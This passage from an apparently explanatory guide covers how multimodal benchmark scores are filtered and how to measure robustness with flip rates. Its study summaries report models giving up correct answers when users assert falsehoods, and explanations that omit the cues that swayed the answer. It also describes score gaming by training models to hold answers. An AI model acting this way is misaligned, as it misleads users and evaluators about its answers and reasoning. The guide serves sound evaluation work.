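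B-Clean treats a question as compromised if any model answers it correctly without the image, so it also removes questions that models got right by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, and the filter would remove them. With ten models, it would remove 89%. On MicroVQA, the overlap between the models suggests that luck played a large part. If each model's correct answers without images had been scattered at random over the questions, about 219 questions would have survived, and 240 did. A fixed set of compromised questions would have produced much more overlap, so more questions would have survived.

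Filtering rules are less sensitive to lucky guesses when they require models to agree. Ok and colleagues drop a question when at least two thirds of the models answer it correctly without seeing the image. If three models were guessing, this rule would remove about 10% of five-option questions. The MMMU-Pro rule would remove almost none through guessing.

GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA (37 correct answers out of 240) is below chance. Guessing among five options would average 20%, and *MicroVQA* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives a random score of 22.0%. The score is this low because the filter keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so whenever the model gives the same answer with the image, it is wrong again. A model that repeated its earlier answer on a quarter of these questions and guessed on the rest would score 15%. The 15.4%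 is therefore not an estimate of how well GPT-5.1 reads microscope images. Asadi and colleagues caution against treating the filtered scores as absolute, or comparing them with scores of models that took no part in the filtering.

A question with a wrong official answer is more likely than most to survive the filtering, because models seldom choose that answer. If 5% of MicroVQA's official answers were wrong and the three models matched them only by chance, about 27 of the 52 faulty questions would remain, making up 11% of the filtered test. The 5% is hypothetical, but Mohammad and Younis estimate that nearly one in ten POPE questions has a wrong or ambiguous label.

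Using particular models to make a test harder can also put those models at a disadvantage. MicroVQA used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find ways to answer draft questions without reasoning from the image, then used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions to block those shortcuts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 82.2% to 51.7%, and it lost first place to OpenAI's o1, which fell from 81.6% to 52.8%. GPT-4o dropped from fourth to sixth of seven models. MicroVQA acknowledges a small bias against the models it used.

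A useful check on any filter is to compare it with deleting the same number of questions at random. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran this check on a filter that looks for patterns a text-only model can learn from the test itself. They measured how the filter changed the gap between a model's scores with and without the visual input.

On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about space and distance in videos, hand-written rules based on such patterns removed 54% of the questions. The gap for one specially trained model widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random deletion left it at 12.4. On MMMU, removing 100 questions with the automatic filter widened another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range for random deletion. GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, so the filter probably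 failed there because the model was using general knowledge. Asadi and colleagues report no such comparison for B-Clean.

### Reading a score at a model launch

The public usually sees multimodal results as a single score or rank. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an August 2026 article about Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, lists MMMU-Pro among the tests on which the model beats all others. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it reported the highest score of any model on a finance benchmark from the company Hebbia, with gains in interpreting documents, charts and tables. Buyers can't tell from either statement how many of the answers depended on an image. There is little evidence on how often developers publish text-only baselines, but in 2026 Asadi and colleagues were still urging that tests without the image become standard.

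Some benchmark designers publish scores without the images. *OmniVCBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about figures from cell-biology papers, reports that GPT-5.6-sol scored 57.3% with the images and 34.7% without them on a sample of 300 questions. Chance is 16.7%, so the model kept about 44% of its advantage over guessing when the images were removed. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 23.0% with the images and 24.0% without. From the scores with images alone, a reader could tell which model was better, but not that the images had helped only GPT-5.6-sol.

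Claude Opus 5's rank on MMMU-Pro is evidence that it answers college-level questions with images better than the models it was compared with, at least on a similar mix of questions. Removing more questions that can be answered from text alone probably wouldn't change its lead, because the original filter changed the ranking so little. A score far above the 45–50% that earlier models achieved without images would be fairly good evidence that it uses the images on many questions, though a newer model may also be better at answering without them.

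Small leads mean little because, at 80% accuracy on 1,730 questions, the margin of error is about two points either way. Different scoring rules can also make similar scores incomparable. *HumanSightBench* (2026) counts a question as correct if any of three attempts is right, so a model with a 20% chance on each independent attempt would get credit 49% of the time. The benchmark also leaves out questions that were too easy for its screening models, so its difficulty depends on which models were used.

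A model with a high score may still abandon a correct answer when a false report contradicts it, or fail to notice that an image is missing. Whether it is the best choice for an inspector looking for missing equipment depends on how much its error rises on misleading questions and how many of those questions the inspector will ask.

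## How to measure robustness alongside accuracy

A buyer can learn much more from the same questions by asking each one in several versions and comparing the answers. Seven versions are enough to separate most of the failures that a single score hides. Suppose the original question is "What is on the stove?", the photograph shows a kettle on a stove, and the options are a kettle, a frying pan, a saucepan and a cake tin.

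### Seven versions of each question

| Version | In the example | Error it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The photograph and the question | Counting an answer as abandoned when the model never had it right |
| Misleading text | "The bacon is starting to crisp in the hot fat." | Assuming that a correct answer will survive contradiction |
| Helpful text | "Steam is starting to come out of the narrow spout." | Mistaking a model that ignores all added text for one that judges it well |
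| Neutral text of equal length | "The apartment is on the third floor of the building." | Blaming false content for a change that any extra text would cause |
| Reworded | "Which object is standing on the stove?" | Trusting an answer that depends on one particular phrasing |
| No image | The question and options alone | Crediting vision with answers that come from the wording |
| Changed image | The same kitchen with a saucepan on the stove | Mistaking a fixed answer for a steady one |

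The misleading sentence describes a frying pan without naming it, because text that favors a particular wrong option does the most harm. Le and colleagues took precautions worth copying. They kept the options in the same order in every version, had people check each text, and dropped any question whose truthful text gave away the wording of an option.

Helpful text serves the same purpose as the truthful notes that Lee and colleagues used with chest X-rays. It should be attributed to the same source as the misleading text, because the source affects how models respond. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small models without images, giving them a reference note that supported the right answer. Presenting the same note as the user's opinion lowered the share of wrong answers that the models corrected by 7 to 15 percentage points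 on average. If a tester attributes the true statements to a textbook and the false ones to a user, the comparison will confuse the effect of truth with the effect of authority.

The changed image tests whether a model's answer depends on what the image shows. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) uses a strict rule that counts an error as reliance on language if the model answers correctly without an image and repeats that answer when an altered image makes it wrong. The alteration may also make the image harder to read, so it helps to ask a control question about the same altered image, as Mohammad and Younis did.

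### What to count, and what to divide by

The tester needs the answer to every question in every version, because totals can't show which answers changed.

| Measure | Count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Negative flip rate | Right originally, wrong with misleading text | Questions right originally |
| Flips to the suggested answer | Negative flips that land on the option the text favored | All negative flips |
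| Helpful flip rate | Wrong originally, right with helpful text | Questions wrong originally |
| Text-only accuracy above chance | Right without the image, minus the number expected from guessing | All questions |
| Unchanged-answer rate | Same answer with and without the image, right or wrong | All questions |
| Share correct in all conditions | Right in all six versions that have an image | All questions |

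The last measure leaves out the version without an image, because the best response there may be to decline. The tester should also calculate the negative flip rate for neutral text and subtract it:

effect of false content = negative flip rate with misleading text − negative flip rate with neutral text

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, provide a good example of why individual answers and denominators matter. They distorted images instead of adding text, using 49 kinds of change such as blur, noise and turning the picture upside down. They counted two kinds of flip separately, each as a share of all questions. A harmful flip goes from right to wrong, a helpful one goes from wrong to right, and the fall in accuracy is the difference:

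fall in accuracy = harmful flips − helpful flips

Turning the images upside down lowered accuracy on MMMU-Pro by an average of 4.2 points across nine open models, because 8.3% of answers changed from right to wrong and 4.1% changed from wrong to right. On MMBench, the figures were 12.4% and 2.0%. For one small Qwen model on MMMU-Pro, more answers became right than became wrong over all the distortions, so damaging the images slightly raised its accuracy.

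As a share of originally correct answers, harmful flips come to about 14% on MMBench and 23% on MMMU-Pro, so MMMU-Pro looks more fragile by this measure. The shares above give the opposite order because the models originally answered about 88% of MMBench questions correctly, but only about 36% of those in MMMU-Pro. Lucky guesses probably account for some of the 23%, since a model that is right only a third of the time on questions with up to ten options is probably guessing fairly often. Some flips on either benchmark may also be correct, because turning a picture upside down can change the answer to a question about position.

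Saxena and colleagues also tested the nine models on MMMU-Pro without the images. Baseline accuracies ranged from 31% to 42%, but text-only accuracies ranged from 20% to 27%, so the better models' extra accuracy came mostly from the images. The rank correlation between baseline accuracy and the share of it retained without images, calculated from the published scores, is −0.63. This is further evidence that more accurate models don't generally rely more on text, at least on a benchmark whose designers had already filtered out many questions that need no image.

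### Why one number isn't enough

Checking how often helpful text corrects a model's answers exposes a model that ignores all added text, which would otherwise look perfect because its negative flip rate is zero. Changing an image so that the original answer becomes wrong exposes a model that ignores all images, which would otherwise look steady. A model that repeats whatever the text suggests will have the best possible helpful flip rate but the worst possible negative flip rate.

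Real models show milder forms of the first pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) asked models text-only questions and added a claim that contradicted the model's usual answer. When the claim came from the user, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the rates were 98% and 27%. In half of the questions, the model's usual answer was wrong and the added claim was correct, so Opus 5 rejected many useful corrections. A test that used only false claims from users would have made Opus 5 look better than Sonnet 5 at judging evidence.

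The same problem affects comparisons between accuracy and fragility. In a text-only test for *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 open models that several other models all agreed on a different answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more accurate models tended to keep more of their correct answers when the others were wrong (a correlation of 0.67), but they also tended to accept fewer corrections when the others were right (−0.42). So accurate models may have lower flip rates partly because they are more reluctant to change any answer.

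A flip rate is even harder to interpret if it ignores whether the original answer was correct. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) examined this in a text-only test of eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each conversation contained a question, the model's answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. The control omitted only the user's line. The effect of the line is the share of answers that changed with it minus the share that changed without it. The subtraction matters because some models change their answers even without pressure. On some of the harder arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about a quarter of its answers in the control.

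Six of the models answered arithmetic problems, for which the researchers knew the correct answers. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than its correct ones. Haiku 4.5 did the reverse, giving up correct answers 16.5 points more often. A flip rate does not distinguish Sonnet 4.6's changes, which were mostly corrections, from Haiku 4.5's, which were mostly cases of giving in.

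Written calculations may explain this. Under most of the polite objections, the share of Sonnet 4.6's replies with written calculations rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and the great majority of those replies ended on the correct side. Most of Haiku 4.5's flips came in replies without written calculations.

The wording of the objection also changed which models looked fragile. On 240 short moral dilemmas, Huang and Zhang compared lines that stated the opposite opinion with lines that only questioned the answer. The model rankings under the two kinds of line were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini moved by 38 points after a stated opinion but only 5 after mild doubt, while Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 and 22 points respectively. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so these figures measure movement rather than error.

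Two other results are useful for designing image tests. A user's line had an effect nearly 40 points larger on questions where the model had given mixed answers over repeated tries than on questions where it had always given the same answer. A flip rate therefore depends on how many borderline questions the test includes. Pressure also made models more likely to answer "no", whichever way round the researchers had phrased the question. Testers using yes/no questions should ask each one in both directions, such as "Is the lung collapsed?" and "Is the lung fully expanded?", and average the results.

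The models Huang and Zhang tested were given no images, and the user's message contained no evidence. Self-correction could be more common when a model can check its answer against an image after an objection. Testers can find out by applying misleading text to questions the model got right and helpful text to questions it got wrong.

### Does the explanation reveal the influence?

If a model always mentioned the text that had swayed it, a user could catch many flips by reading the explanation. To test whether models do this, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, added two kinds of cue to visual questions. They used written hints that suggested a wrong option and marks on the image that suggested the same one. They recorded whether the model chose that option and whether its explanation mentioned the cue.

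In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named polygon colors in 50 scenes that it had answered correctly without any cue. The last column gives 95% intervals.

| | Marks only | Marks and hint | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the endorsed wrong answer | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 | +10 (2 to 18) |
| Did so without mentioning any cue | 40 of 50 | 6 of 50 | −68 (−80 to −56) |

Anyone who measured only unmentioned influence would have concluded that the model had improved enormously, when it had become slightly easier to mislead. The explanations were also incomplete. Of the 49 wrong answers in the second column, 35 had explanations that mentioned only the written hint, and eight had explanations that mentioned the marks. Either the model failed to detect the marks or it left them out of its explanations, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

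The researchers then asked the model to cite its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon scenes, the number of wrong answers that didn't mention a cue fell from six to zero, but the model still chose the endorsed wrong option in 39 scenes. On 65 recolored photographs, the error rate rose from 83% to 95% after the same request.

This study is small and its models have 4 to 9 billion parameters. Adding a written hint also makes the influence both stronger and easier for a model to mention. Three of the four models followed the main pattern on polygons. Results varied widely in a few runs with commercial models. One GPT-6 model chose the endorsed wrong option on 19 of 22 questions about art style or visual similarity and never mentioned a cue, while a small Gemini model followed the cues in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned them every time. Still, the results show that acknowledgment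 is a poor substitute for a flip rate. A tester who collects explanations should report the number of flips the model acknowledged alongside the total number of flips.

### A scorecard for two models

Cedar and Maple are invented models that each answered all seven versions of 1,000 four-option questions, without declining any. The table gives percentages with 95% confidence intervals, except for text-only accuracy above chance, which is in percentage points.

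| Measure | Cedar | Maple |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 86.0 (83.7–88.0) | 82.0 (79.5–84.3) |
| Accuracy with misleading text | 52.2 (49.1–55.3) | 74.2 (71.4–76.8) |
| Accuracy with helpful text | 96.4 (95.1–97.4) | 88.4 (86.3–90.2) |
| Negative flip rate, misleading text | 40.0 (36.8–43.3) | 10.0 (8.1–12.2) |
| Negative flip rate, neutral text | 3.0 (2.1–4.4) | 5.0 (3.7–6.7) |
| Flips to the suggested answer | 90.1 (86.5–92.8) | 80.5 (70.6–87.6) |
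| Helpful flip rate | 80.0 (72.6–85.8) | 40.0 (33.1–47.3) |
| Paraphrase flip rate | 9.0 (7.4–10.9) | 11.0 (9.2–13.1) |
| Text-only accuracy above chance | 20.0 (16.9–23.1) | 10.0 (7.1–13.0) |
| Unchanged-answer rate | 47.0 (43.9–50.1) | 35.0 (32.1–38.0) |
| Right with both images | 74.0 (71.2–76.6) | 70.0 (67.1–72.8) |
| Share correct in all conditions | 43.0 (40.0–46.1) | 60.0 (56.9–63.0) |

Cedar's negative flip rate is 40% (344 of its 860 correct answers), and Maple's is 10% (82 of 820). Subtracting each model's flip rate under neutral text leaves 37 points for Cedar and 5 for Maple, so about half of Maple's flips would probably have happened with any extra sentence.

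The intervals for baseline accuracy overlap, yet Cedar is very likely to be the more accurate model. Both models answered the same questions, so what matters is how often only one of them was right. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analyzing these paired differences. Suppose Cedar alone was right on 110 questions and Maple alone on 70. The difference is 4 points, and its standard error is

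√(110 + 70 − (110 − 70)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0134

which gives a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 6.6 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different questions would give 0.8 to 7.2.

A buyer choosing between the models needs to know how often the accompanying text will mislead. If a share m of the texts are misleading and the rest are helpful, then

expected accuracy = (1 − m) × accuracy with helpful text + m × accuracy with misleading text

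This is 96.4 − 44.2m for Cedar and 88.4 − 14.2m for Maple. The two are equal when m is about 27%. Sampling error alone gives that figure a rough 95% interval of 20% to 33%, if we treat the four accuracies as independent.

A museum might use the models to label photographs of its collection, supplying curators' notes of which 3% are wrong. Cedar would get about 95% of the labels right and Maple 88%. An insurer might use the same models to compare photographs of damaged cars with the owners' descriptions in disputed claims, where perhaps 40% of the descriptions are false. Maple would be right about 83% of the time and Cedar 79%. That four-point difference could understate Maple's value to the insurer, whose purpose in using the model is to catch false descriptions.

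These predictions assume that real texts resemble the ones in the test. Misleading test texts are usually written to favor one wrong option, while real mistakes may be vaguer or easier to spot. Many real texts are also neither helpful nor misleading. The insurer could improve the predictions by comparing a few hundred past descriptions with the photographs and running both models on those cases.

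The share of questions answered correctly in all conditions favors Maple, but it would be a bad way to choose a model for the museum. A question counts only if the model answers it correctly in its original form, so the measure gives no credit for using helpful text to correct an error. A model that ignored every added sentence could score very well.

### Cost, refusals and repeated runs

Running seven versions of 1,000 questions three times each produces 21,000 answers per model. This is usually affordable for short multiple-choice answers. Writing and checking 3,000 added texts and finding 1,000 suitable second images will often cost more than running the models.

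Using a random sample of questions reduces the amount of testing needed. Saxena and colleagues tested 135 settings on a fifth of each benchmark, chosen to preserve the mix of subjects. On MMMU-Pro, this reduced the number of answers per model from about 359,000 to 72,000. The right sample size depends on the comparison. With 200 questions, a tester could easily distinguish Cedar's flip rate from Maple's, but the interval for their difference in baseline accuracy would include zero.

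Refusals need their own column because researchers count them differently. Lee and colleagues counted invalid answers as wrong. Khoramfar and colleagues let models answer "unsure" and counted a change from a correct diagnosis to "unsure" as a deterioration. Huang and Zhang excluded invalid replies, then checked whether their main results would hold if all the missing replies had gone one way. Suppose a model originally gets 800 questions right, and misleading text makes it answer 100 of these wrongly and decline another 100. Its negative flip rate is 12.5% if only wrong answers count and 25% if refusals count too. A hospital that sends every refusal to a doctor might care mainly about the lower figure.

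For free-form answers, researchers also have to decide what counts as a flip. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) relays the concern that researchers typically score sycophancy with an automated judge that nobody has checked against human judgment. Having people grade a few hundred of the same answers is a safeguard that takes little effort.

Repeated runs are necessary because many models don't give the same answer every time. According to *evalci* (2026), scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Running the original version twice measures this noise. If 4% of correct answers become wrong on the second run with nothing changed, a 5% flip rate under neutral text is little evidence that the text distracted the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null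 test, comparing two samples from the same model to check whether the method finds a difference where none exists.

Repeated runs also help to identify lucky guesses, as in Ahmed and colleagues' conversations about medical scans. Hussain and Nielbo instead kept only the correct answers that the tested models had maintained when one other model disagreed. When four models then disagreed, the tested models gave up 14.7% of these answers on MMLU, compared with 73.4% of the other correct answers. That filter selects for a tendency to keep answers under disagreement as well as for knowledge, so selecting answers that are right in several runs of the original question seems to isolate knowledge better.

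More answers don't always mean more evidence. Five rewordings of 1,000 questions produce 5,000 answers, but if a model always answers all five alike, they contain no more information than 1,000. An interval that treats them as independent would be too narrow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. *evalci* reports that standard errors can more than triple after a proper correction for repeated answers to the same question. The usual remedy is to resample whole questions:

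1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every version and every run of each question drawn.
3. Recalculate all the measures for both models.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results for each measure.

This also gives intervals for differences between the models, and for quantities such as the crossing point between Cedar and Maple.

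### Private questions and gamed scores

A model may have memorized public questions, and its developer may have trained it on the same kinds of misleading text. Private questions reduce both risks. Khoramfar and colleagues, for example, collected brain scans from hospitals instead of using images from public benchmarks. But outsiders can't check a private answer key, and errors in answer keys have distorted several of the public tests. Sending questions to a commercial model also reveals them to its developer. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and a sample of the questions, let an independent group audit the rest, and replace some of the questions in each round.

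Keeping the questions private won't stop a developer from training a model to keep its answers whether or not they are correct. Ma and colleagues trained a small Llama model to keep its correct answers when a user objected. On a fact-checking dataset, the share of correct answers it gave up fell by 33 points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected after receiving evidence fell by about 50 points. Training it both to keep correct answers and to correct wrong ones avoided the trade-off on three of four datasets, though results for the other three models were mixed. A prompt can have a similar effect. The strongest published prompt that Hussain and Nielbo tested raised the share of correct MMLU answers that models kept by 7.9 points but lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 15.3 points.

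Reporting the negative and helpful flip rates together exposes this kind of gaming and reveals real improvements. When Hussain and Nielbo asked models to reason before answering, both rates improved on subjects such as mathematics, where a model can work out the answer. The share of correct answers the models kept rose by 7.2 points, and the share of corrections they accepted rose by 9.6. An image might help in a similar way by giving the model something to check the text against. Le and colleagues tried to strengthen that check by adjusting their models' internal activations as the models answered. Accuracy rose by 7.0 points with text that favored a wrong option and fell by 1.3 points with truthful text. If every text were one kind or the other, the adjustment would raise overall accuracy when more than about 16% of the texts were misleading.

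A subtler way to game the test is to learn what misleading text looks like. If a program writes all the false sentences and people write all the true ones, a model could learn to reject sentences in the program's style without using the picture. The tester can check for this by giving the model the added texts without the images. A kettle and a frying pan are equally plausible on a stove, so without the photograph the model should follow "bacon" about as readily as "steam". If it rejects the false sentences more often than the true ones, something in the text distinguishes them, and the tester needs to rewrite them.
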